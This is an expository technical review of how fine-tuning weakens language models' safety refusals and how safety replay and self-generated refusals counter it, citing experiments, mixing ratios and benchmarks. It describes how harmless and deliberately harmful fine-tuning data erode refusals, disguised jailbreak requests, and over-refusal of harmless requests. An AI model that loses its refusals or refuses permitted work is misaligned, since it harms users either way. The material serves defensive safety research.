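# Preserving Refusals During Fine-Tuning with Safety Replay and Self-Generated Responses

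## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and how replay counters it

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general chat model to a particular job, such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. The chat model has usually already been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as how to break into someone's house. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

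One defence is safety replay, in which the developer mixes safety examples (harmful requests paired with safe responses, usually refusals) into the new training data so that the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the task. Another is to train the model on answers it wrote itself, on the theory that these should change its earlier behaviour less. Most of the evidence on both comes from open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, or "weights" (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small by 2026 standards.

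### Fine-tuning, refusal training and forgetting

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a request together with a target response and adjusts the weights so that the response becomes more probable. Each training example has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a response *a*. Over *m* examples, training minimises the loss

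$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss breaks up into one term per token. If the data contain no harmful requests, no term in the sum holds the model's answers to such requests in place, and they are free to drift.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix, written as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

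Developers teach refusals with the same tools, fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals and then usually training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on human judgments scores the model's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. People in the field call a model trained this way "aligned".

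A neural network keeps old and new skills in the same weights, so training on a new task can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have known this since the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats refusal training as the model's first task and the user's fine-tuning as its second. On this view, the loss of refusals is an ordinary case of forgetting, and the usual remedies for forgetting can be tried on it.

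### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The standard demonstration that fine-tuning weakens refusals is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023). The team fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on widely used instruction datasets. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions with machine-written answers, and Dolly has roughly 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. The team also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. To imitate a developer who had not considered safety, they searched Alpaca and Dolly for sensitive phrases and removed the safety-related examples they found, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. They trained each model for one pass through the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

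The models were tested on 330 harmful instructions written for the study, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
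| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

(The starting rates for one model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The team used the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.)

LoRA did not prevent the damage. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama's rate to 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning, but the LoRA run also used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so the comparison does not show that LoRA itself is worse. Qi and colleagues found that in full fine-tuning, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily add to it. In every harmless dataset they tried, refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than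 for other categories, a difference that averaging over all 330 instructions hides.

They offered two possible causes, forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not decide between them. The content of the harmless data also matters. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found across seven models that some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others.

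### Why the first few tokens matter

The leading explanation is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest nearly as it was, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues. Refusals do tend to open with stock phrases. On the same 330 harmful instructions, now a benchmark called HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

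Their most informative experiment used base models, which have had no refusal training. With no added text, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A model can continue a refusal after pretraining alone, so refusal training can get most of its effect by making the opening more likely. Consistent with this, the aligned models' token probabilities on harmful answers differed most from those of their base versions over the opening tokens.

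Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. Human writers do not write examples that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Under RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what the model would write after one.

Qi and colleagues hypothesize that harmless data can disturb those openings because aligned models have also learned stock openings for ordinary requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually start with the answer. On this account, the model gives the first tokens of the task answers a low probability, so the loss there is high and the first training steps strongly change its predictions at the same positions where refusals begin. The timing is consistent with this, since close to nine-tenths of the damage came in the first ten steps.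 When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SQL Create Context, a dataset of database queries, the attack success rate (ASR, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer) rose from 1.5% to 13.6% within ten steps and reached only 14.9% after more than 600. On Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, it was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end.

Timing alone does not prove the mechanism, and a test in the same work supports it only partly. The researchers changed the loss to resist movement away from the original model's probabilities, strongly over the first five tokens and weakly afterwards. Llama's ASR after fine-tuning on Samsum was then 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with nearly the same summarisation score. But a weak constraint applied evenly to all tokens did almost as well, at 3.9%, and equally well on the database queries, so for harmless data the benefit did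 not depend on singling out the opening tokens. The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, when most of the damage happens, though Qi and colleagues credit the constraint with most of the gain. Their account of how refusals work seems solid, while their explanation of why harmless data break them is plausible but less well tested.

The size of the problem varied widely in the same experiments. Llama's ASR rose only from 1.5% to 3.3% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gemma's ASR, with training at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, barely changed on any of the three datasets.

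Refusal training can also be made deeper, so that it affects more than the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests with responses that often start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. The model then lost less of its safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. However, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model has to work with the depth of refusal training it already has.

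### From rehearsal to safety replay

Replay is much older than chat models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of how networks can learn one task after another, describes it as perhaps the most widely used approach. The simplest version stores some of the old data and keeps training on it. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, which doesn't need the old data. It feeds made-up inputs to the trained network and mixes the resulting input-output pairs, which record how the network already behaves, into the new training set.

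Random noise is good enough as replay input for very simple tasks but not for images, so Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, trained a "generator" network that imitates past inputs alongside a "solver" network that does the task. When a new task arrives, the generator supplies imitation inputs, the old solver labels them, and the new solver learns from these and the new data together. On a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, this kept accuracy close to its full level on every task, while random noise with recorded labels did not help. The replayed material has to resemble what the network should remember, and the same is true for refusals. However, in a test with two kinds of digit image, networks trained without replay did slightly better on the new kind.

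The generator is the weak point because, according to the 2024 review, good ones are hard to train, especially when data arrive in stages or are complex. The idea has come back for language models because a chat model already generates text.

Qi and colleagues also made an early attempt to protect an aligned model by mixing in safety data. Before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, they added pairs of harmful requests and refusals that Federico Bianchi and colleagues had used on a model without refusal training. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The rate had been 5.5% before fine-tuning, so replay prevented only part of the increase. Qi and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the original refusals came from RLHF and the repair used only supervised examples. Later studies got much stronger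 effects from a few hundred examples, so the weak result was probably due more to that particular combination of data and model than to replay itself.

Alssum and colleagues then compared a set of continual-learning methods on three tasks and three model families. All gave a lower attack success rate than plain fine-tuning. The best method replayed stored safety examples and trained the model to match its own earlier token scores on them (logit distillation).

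### The mixed objective

Nearly every version of replay minimises the same kind of sum, a task loss plus a weighted replay loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$$

In the simplest case, the replay loss has the same form as the task loss but is averaged over the replay buffer, the fixed set of safety examples that the developer replays. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes mistakes on safety examples relative to mistakes on the task.

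Many developers never choose λ. They shuffle the safety examples into the task data and train as usual, but this fixes a weight all the same. Let *r* be the mixing ratio, the share of the whole training set that comes from the buffer. The average loss over the mixed set is

$$(1-r)\,L_{\text{task}} + r\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

Dividing by 1 − *r* leaves the minimum where it was and gives

$$L_{\text{task}} + \frac{r}{1-r}\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

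so that λ = *r*/(1 − *r*). (The division also rescales the training steps a little, like a small change in learning rate.) With 1,000 replay examples and 9,000 task examples, *r* is 10% and λ is about 0.11. At *r* = 50%, λ is 1. Some studies report replay examples as a percentage of the task data instead of the whole. That figure is λ itself: 1,000 divided by 9,000 is 0.11. At low ratios the two conventions nearly agree, and at high ones they come apart badly.

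The formula holds when every example counts equally. Much training code averages over tokens instead, and then a short refusal weighs less than a long task answer, so *r* should be the share of response tokens. Other code averages the two losses separately. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, add 500 replay examples to 5,000 task examples, which would give λ = 0.1 under plain mixing. But they average each loss on its own within a batch and add them with weight 1, so replay counts for far more than its share of the data suggests. Two studies with the same mixing ratio may be training on quite different objectives. (Older papers can also reverse the symbol: in the objective of Shin and colleagues, *r* is the share of new data.)

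### What to measure

A trial of replay needs to measure three things. The attack success rate shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. The task score shows how well the model learned the fine-tuning task, using a measure suited to that task, such as accuracy for maths problems or overlap with a reference text for summaries. Any one of these is easy to improve if the others are allowed to get worse. For example, a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless because it refuses harmless requests too.

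Many studies measure attack success rate (ASR) with *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. The researchers also fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to judge answers. An answer counts as harmful if the tested model carries out the request or clearly tries to. Malicious code that does not run therefore still counts, because the benchmark is meant to measure willingness separately from skill.

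Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the 320 text requests in HarmBench's test set and dropped those about copyright, which left 240. If a model gives harmful answers to 125 of them, its attack success rate (ASR) is 125/240, or 52.1%. Each additional harmful answer raises the ASR by about 0.4 points. If the 240 requests are treated as a sample from a larger population, the margin of error at this ASR is about six points either way, so a gap of two or three points between methods is weak evidence of a real difference without repeated runs.

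Measuring over-refusal requires harmless requests that look dangerous, because models rarely refuse ordinary ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten examples, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some involve a harmless target, such as killing a Python process, and others involve fiction, history or definitions. Another 200 requests are slightly edited versions that are unsafe, included to catch models that comply with everything. XSTest has since become easy for stronger models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process to produce 80,000 requests. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them into harmless ones, and a panel of three models voted on whether the results were safe. OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of about 1,000 requests that at least three of the largest or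 newest models had refused, so a high refusal rate on it does not mean that a model refuses the same share of everyday questions.

Most of these tests are scored by automated judges, and the result depends on which judge is used. The crudest method searches responses for phrases such as "I cannot". Cui and colleagues found that this came within 2.4 points of GPT-4's results on refusals for the models they sampled. It is riskier as a test of harm. Mazeika and colleagues showed that, with this method, changing the maximum response length can shift ASR by up to 30%, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens. In the 2023 experiments, Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca scored 16.1% with the GPT-4 judge and 5.2% on another benchmark with keyword matching. Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters on 400 responses. Agreement was moderate on the five-point scale (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect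 and 0 is chance) and much better when responses were simply labeled harmful or not (0.79). ASR figures from different studies are rarely comparable, so comparisons within one study are more reliable.

All three measurements need a baseline from the original model, before any fine-tuning, because models described as "aligned" refuse at very different rates. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with the system prompt it shipped with, fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model refused almost none of the harmless requests, but it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested. Cui and colleagues saw the same trade-off across 32 models, with a correlation of 0.89 between the models' rankings for refusing toxic requests and for refusing harmless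 ones.

Replay preserves the flaws a model had before fine-tuning. The 52.1% in the worked example is the ASR that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 before any fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 5.8%, but it refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in their OR-Bench-Hard sample, compared with 13.0% for Mistral. Fine-tuning on three tasks in a row without replay raised the average ASR to 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. Undoing all of that damage would still leave Mistral answering about half of the harmful requests and Llama refusing nearly three-quarters of the harmless but suspicious-looking ones.

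## How many safety examples to mix in

The usual advice is to add a few hundred safety examples, or about 3% to 5% of the task data, which is a sensible starting point for a small open model. But this advice comes from an experiment in which models learned to refuse for the first time. Fewer experiments have tested models that already refuse, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Where "a few hundred" comes from

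In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They drew the harmful requests from a collection of questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the team reviewed by hand. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture, using LoRA for four passes through the data.

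To score harm, the team trained a small model on human ratings from 0 (no harm) to 4 and cross-checked its scores with OpenAI's moderation tool. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the team checked by hand. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples (0.5% of the mixed data) and were much lower with 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%). The two other models behaved similarly.

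Adding safety examples hardly changed general ability. With 2,000 of them, LLaMA 7B scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, against 77.2% with none. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it scored 79.3% against 79.7%. But over-refusal increased, and with 2,000 examples the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data held too few harmless requests that look dangerous. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the trend is clearer than the exact number of safety examples at which over-refusal becomes serious.

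All three were base models with no refusal training to lose, so the experiment shows how many examples it takes to teach refusals, which may differ from the number it takes to keep them. A chat model might need fewer because it already refuses, or more if a few hundred short refusals are a poor substitute for whatever its developer originally used. In Qi and colleagues' early test, the same safety examples only partly protected GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bianchi and colleagues tested no more than 2,000 examples and did not study whether larger models need more.

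### Tests on models that already refuse

Alssum and colleagues adopted the rule anyway, citing the 2023 experiment, and set their default at 5% of the task data. They then tested whether a smaller share would work. They had first trained Llama 2 7B to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that resemble them. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, 90% of them GSM8K maths problems and 10% harmful requests with harmful answers, to imitate a customer who uploads bad data. Without protection, the fine-tuned model had an ASR of 76.7% and a maths score of 22.4%.

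They varied the buffer size for dark experience replay (DER), the logit distillation method that performed best in their main comparison, and for Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and task data.

| Safety examples | Share of task data | DER: ASR | DER: maths score | Lisa: ASR | Lisa: maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 3.5% | 21.8% | 3.1% | 19.4% |
| 150 | 3% | 2.4% | 20.4% | 1.6% | 19.6% |
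| 250 | 5% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 20.0% |

Fifty safety examples provided nearly all of the benefit, even when the fine-tuning set included harmful data, and the difference between 150 and 250 examples is too small to be meaningful.

This result is encouraging for developers with little safety data, but it does not show that a 1% mixing ratio is enough. In DER, the developer sets λ separately, so cutting the buffer from 250 examples to 50 reduces the variety of refusals but not necessarily how strongly training favors refusal. Shuffling only 50 safety examples into 5,000 task examples reduces both. Alssum and colleagues tested plain mixing as a baseline with 250 examples and got an ASR of 5.8%, but they did not test it with fewer.

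They also reported over-refusal only for the largest buffer. With that buffer, DER refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests and Lisa refused 18.0%, against 1.3% for the unprotected model. A smaller buffer might lower those rates, which would be the best reason to use one, but these results don't show whether it does.

Very small amounts can also fail. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) mixed about 30 of each model's own earlier training examples into the new data as a simple precaution. When the new data were deliberately harmful, two comparison models still ended with attack success rates above 75%. Only a model that had learned during pretraining to reflect on safety kept a low rate, so whether 30 examples are enough may depend on the model.

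### Why harm rose again at high ratios

Replaying more safety examples does not always reduce harm. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) varied the mixing ratio from 0 to 0.3, using safety examples that each model had generated itself. They measured ASR on four sets of harmful requests. The hardest was WildJailbreak, in which many requests are disguised to get past a model's refusals.

Mixing in safety examples at a ratio of 0.1 worked best. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak from 2.94% to 1.67% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. At higher ratios, ASR rose again in most cases. Llama 3 8B's ASR on the same test rose from 0.86% at a ratio of 0.1 to 8.07% near 0.3, and from 0.62% to 4.54% after fine-tuning on another set of maths problems. The team repeated each experiment three times, and increases of this size are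 unlikely to be noise.

Fang and colleagues suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise, which makes the model less able to distinguish what it should refuse. Their own theoretical results fit this explanation poorly. They give an upper limit on the loss of safety, and the part of that limit that depends on the amount of replay is proportional to 1/λ. As the replay ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.3, λ grows from 0.11 to 0.43, so the limit gets tighter. Harm could still increase within the limit, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

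Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 had an ASR of 10.50% on WildJailbreak, and fine-tuning without replay raised it to 22.88%. At 8.07%, the model trained with the high ratio was still slightly safer than the original. The high ratio therefore removed most of an improvement over the original model, and any explanation has to account for where that improvement came from.

The protection came largely from hard examples, which are requests that Llama 3 generated and then answered unsafely. Fang and colleagues had the model write refusals to these requests and kept the corrected pairs. At a ratio of 0.1, this brought its average ASR across all tasks and tests down to 0.58%, compared with 4.99% when they dropped those pairs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *DataRx* that refusals of requests the model used to answer protect it better than refusals of requests it already refused.

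But hard examples are scarce. They typically made up less than 10% of the generated data, and Fang and colleagues used equal numbers of hard and easy examples only until the hard ones ran out. For GSM8K they fixed the whole training set at 7,168 examples, so a ratio of 0.1 calls for about 717 safety examples, 358 of them hard, while a ratio of 0.3 calls for 2,150, with 1,075 hard. If only 400 hard examples were available, they would make up half of the safety examples at 0.1 but only 19% at 0.3, with easy ones filling the rest.

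Easy examples are the model's own original answers, so training on them should move it back towards its original behaviour, including its 10.50% ASR. Hard examples push ASR below that. If the easy examples outweigh the hard ones as the ratio grows, ASR should rise from near zero towards 10.50%, and the 8.07% result fits this pattern well.

This is a conjecture, because Fang and colleagues do not report how many hard examples each run contained. It would also explain little about OLMo 2, where correcting the hard examples gave almost the same result as dropping them (0.50% and 0.55%). Repeating the sweep with the share of hard examples fixed at one half would answer much of the question. If harm still rose at 0.3, noise would become a more plausible explanation.

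The sweep also does not measure over-refusal, so although a ratio of 0.1 was the best of those tried for preventing harm, it may not be the best overall.

### Repairing a model with one example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used a single safety example to repair models after fine-tuning had damaged them. The example pairs the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal, and they trained each damaged model on it ten times. They chose it from 256 candidates by searching for the one that would best restore the original model's behaviour on harmful requests without changing its task answers.

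The table shows ASR for three chat models that the team fine-tuned on SQL Create Context, the set of database queries.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

Task scores fell by at most 0.2 points. Even after the team mixed 100 harmful examples into the task data, which raised Llama's ASR to 96.7%, the repair brought it back to zero. To repair GPT-4.1, they used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, and ASR fell from 12.4% to zero.

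They explain this using the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that an example would make to the weights. When they split a refusal's gradient into separate directions, the 20 largest accounted for 86% to 95% of the total squared size in four models. The gradient of one general refusal also overlapped heavily with the average over all 256, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. Different refusals therefore change the weights in much the same way, so one example can substitute for many.

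The choice of example still mattered. In a Llama 2 model that the team had trained on harmful data, a refusal about malware left ASR at 16.4%, while each of three general refusals reduced it to 0.3% or less.

These results don't show that one example is enough for replay. A repair has no task loss, so all ten updates train the model towards refusal and no task updates counteract them. If a developer shuffled the same example into 5,000 task examples, the model would train on it only once per pass, with a λ of 0.0002, and the task updates would soon undo its effect.

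During a safety repair, the model may forget the new task. When Zhang, He and colleagues used more than one safety example, task accuracy dropped noticeably and safety barely improved, so they recommend using only one. That advice doesn't apply to replay, because the model trains on the task throughout.

The evidence for repair is also incomplete, because the team did not check for over-refusal with a test such as XSTest. All three repaired models refused more harmful requests than the originals did, which may mean that the repair made them readier to refuse in general. In a related experiment, the team added the refusal direction directly to the weights. Above 1.2 times the standard strength, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. A one-example repair takes a minute or two and is a good fallback, but anyone who uses it should measure over-refusal afterwards.

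### What a ratio means batch by batch

Training updates the weights on one small batch of examples from the mixture at a time, so a low mixing ratio can leave many batches with no safety examples.

Take 500 replay examples and 5,000 task examples. Replay makes up 500/5,500 of the mixture, or 9.1%. In a random batch of 16, the chance that every example comes from the task is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{500}{5500}\right)^{16} \approx 0.22$$

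so about 22% of the updates include no safety example. At a ratio of 3%, the figure is 0.97 to the power of 16, or about 61%.

Batch size strongly affects how many updates include a safety example. Bianchi and colleagues used batches of 128. With 500 safety examples among 20,500 training examples, only about 4% of their batches would have had none. At the same ratio with batches of 16, about two-thirds would have none.

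The gaps probably matter most at the start, since Qi and colleagues found that most of the damage happens within the first ten updates. At a ratio of 3% and a batch size of 16, about six of those ten updates would contain no safety example, and there is a 23% chance that the first three all lack one. Common training algorithms reduce the effect by averaging gradients over several recent updates. None of the experiments in this section measures the harm from the gaps separately.

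The developer can easily avoid them in any case by reserving a place in every batch for replay. One place in 16 gives a ratio of 6.25%, and a λ of about 0.07 if every example counts equally. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's method of averaging the two losses separately also works if each batch contains some replay.

Reserving places also means that the weight of safety examples in training doesn't depend on how many distinct ones there are. With 5,000 task examples and a ratio of 10%, each pass has about 556 places for replay. A buffer of 50 examples can fill them if each appears about 11 times. This gives refusals plenty of weight with little data, but the model may memorise those 50 exchanges. The DER results suggest that repetition can work, at least over three passes with logit distillation.

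### Changing the ratio during training

A fixed ratio keeps the share of safety examples constant throughout training, though the model may be more likely to lose its refusals at some points than at others. In *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026) use a small neural network that sets the mixture as training goes on. They studied models that learn several tasks in a row, with replay from all the earlier ones.

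Every 50 updates, this controller receives the model's current loss on held-out examples from each task so far, along with how much each loss has changed. It then sets the shares of new and replayed data for the next 50 updates. Shihab and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error over 200 complete runs on a model with 410 million parameters, then used it unchanged on Llama 3 8B. Including the final run, this took about 2.4 times as much compute as one ordinary run on the large model, compared with about 121 times if they had trained the controller directly on the large model. Reusing the controller this way works only if small and large models tend to forget the same things. Across the test sequences, their rankings of the most easily forgotten tasks agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.9, though less well for medical and legal tasks.

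The controller earns a reward for learning the new task and a penalty when losses on old tasks rise. If safety data are available, the reward also includes a safety score:

$$S = \text{share of harmful requests refused} - \gamma \times \text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

Here γ sets how much needless refusals lower the score. With γ = 1, a model that refuses everything scores 100% − 100% = 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing.

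In the most relevant test, Llama 3 8B was trained on safety first, then on code, writing and maths. The last column shows the formula's results with γ = 1.

| Replay method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% | 58.7% | 89.1% | 47.8 |
| Fixed 30% | 67.3% | 86.4% | 53.7 |
| More replay for tasks whose loss is rising | 73.5% | 87.0% | 60.5 |
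| Learned controller | 81.2% | 88.3% | 69.5 |

(The safety score that the paper itself reports for the controller on this sequence is 85.3. The formula cannot produce a score above the 81.2% of harmful requests refused, so the separate rates are a better guide.)

Raising the fixed replay ratio from 10% to 30% increased both refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals. It also slowed learning. Averaged over five task sequences, accuracy on newly learned tasks was 72.4% with no replay, 69.8% with 10% replay, 67.0% with 30% replay and 70.4% with the controller. The 10% and 30% ratios cover replay from all earlier tasks, so by the maths stage safety examples made up only about a third of the replay. These ratios are therefore not comparable with ratios of safety examples alone.

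The controller replayed the most safety data just after the safety stage ended. It cut back while the model learned code, then increased safety replay again during the writing stage, when the change of style began to weaken refusals. The simple rule in the third row achieved much of the gain over fixed replay without a learned controller. It gives more replay to whichever old task is getting worse, and it beat both fixed ratios on harmful requests.

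200 practice runs are hard to justify for someone fine-tuning on a single task. It is more practical to track the loss on a few dozen held-out safety examples and raise the replay share if the loss rises. Any such scheme protects only the behaviour it measures. If the held-out examples include no disguised requests, the model can lose its resistance to them without the loss rising.

### Sweeping the amount

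The right amount of safety examples varies with the model, the task and the safety data, so the most reliable way to choose it is to try several amounts. For a task with 5,000 examples, a sweep could go as follows.

1. Measure ASR, over-refusal and the task score on the original model. Before looking at any results, decide how much worse than the original each safety measure may get and how much of the task gain replay may cost.

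2. Train with 0, 50, 150, 500 and 1,000 safety examples. The mixing ratios are 0%, 1.0%, 2.9%, 9.1% and 16.7%. The run with none shows how much damage there is to prevent, which for some models and tasks is very little.

3. Change only the amount. Use all 5,000 task examples and the same number of passes in every run. (Fang and colleagues fixed the total instead, so their run at a ratio of 0.3 had 30% fewer task examples than the run without replay.) Build each buffer by adding to the smaller one, and keep the same proportions of hard requests and benign contrast examples, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Spread the replay evenly over the batches.

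4. Repeat the promising amounts with at least three random seeds. With 240 harmful requests, one run can't separate an ASR of 4% from one of 6%.

5. Choose the smallest amount that stays within all the limits. Also test the next amount up, to see whether harm or over-refusal is about to rise.

6. If every amount that controls harm causes too much over-refusal, vary the benign contrast examples as well. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a grid of this kind, with 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples and between 600 and 1,400 examples against over-refusal. The best balance came at 1,200 of each. The wording of the refusals may also be at fault. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models that trained only on reasons for refusing, without the refusal statement itself, made fewer needless refusals at every size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

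7. Test the chosen model once on requests that played no part in the sweep. After a dozen or more runs, the winner's scores on the original test requests will be partly luck.

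## Which safety examples to mix in

Adding badly chosen safety examples can leave a model less safe than adding none. Zhang and colleagues, who developed a selection method called DataRx, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, coding and translation. With no safety examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) across the tasks was 20.24%. They then repeated the training with random examples from a public safety dataset, equal to 1% of the task data, or about 70 to 100 examples per task. Examples from Aegis lowered the average ASR to 7.50%, while examples from BeaverTails raised it to 59.23%.

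### Harmful answers in safety datasets

This is probably because many of the BeaverTails answers are harmful. Researchers use "safety dataset" for collections with several purposes, and a dataset for training safety filters needs bad answers as well as good ones. *BeaverTails* (2023) has 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, of which 55.36% are labelled "unsafe". The harmful answers came from the model Alpaca-7B, according to *Representation Noising* (2024). A random sample of 100 pairs would include about 55 with unsafe answers, which train the model to do what it should refuse.

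Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they left out the pairs labelled unsafe. But one of the "safe" reference answers they print begins to explain how to slip an insect into someone's food, so the candidates included at least some bad answers.

The effect of the safety data also depended on the task. After training on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice reasoning questions, Llama's ASR was 79.18% with BeaverTails examples and 1.75% with Aegis examples. After training on translation, it was 13.77% with BeaverTails and 12.03% with Aegis, close to the 13.96% with no safety data. Answer length may explain the difference between tasks. Multiple-choice answers are only a few tokens long, so if the loss averages over tokens, a hundred safety responses can make up a large part of it, but only a small part when the other answers are paragraphs of translated text. This explanation fits coding less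 well, since coding answers are also long and BeaverTails examples still raised ASR from 28.48% to 65.90%.

### Refusals and a spread of subjects

Some kinds of safety examples protect a model better than others, even when every answer is harmless. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort the safety examples from the 2023 LLaMA experiment into four types.

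| Request | Response | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Steps for stealing from Starbucks, refused |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | Religions with "intolerable" customs, answered with a note on tolerance |
| Harmless | Needless refusal | Kentucky's laws on store robberies, answered with a warning not to rob stores |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | A cooking demonstration, answered with an offer to help |

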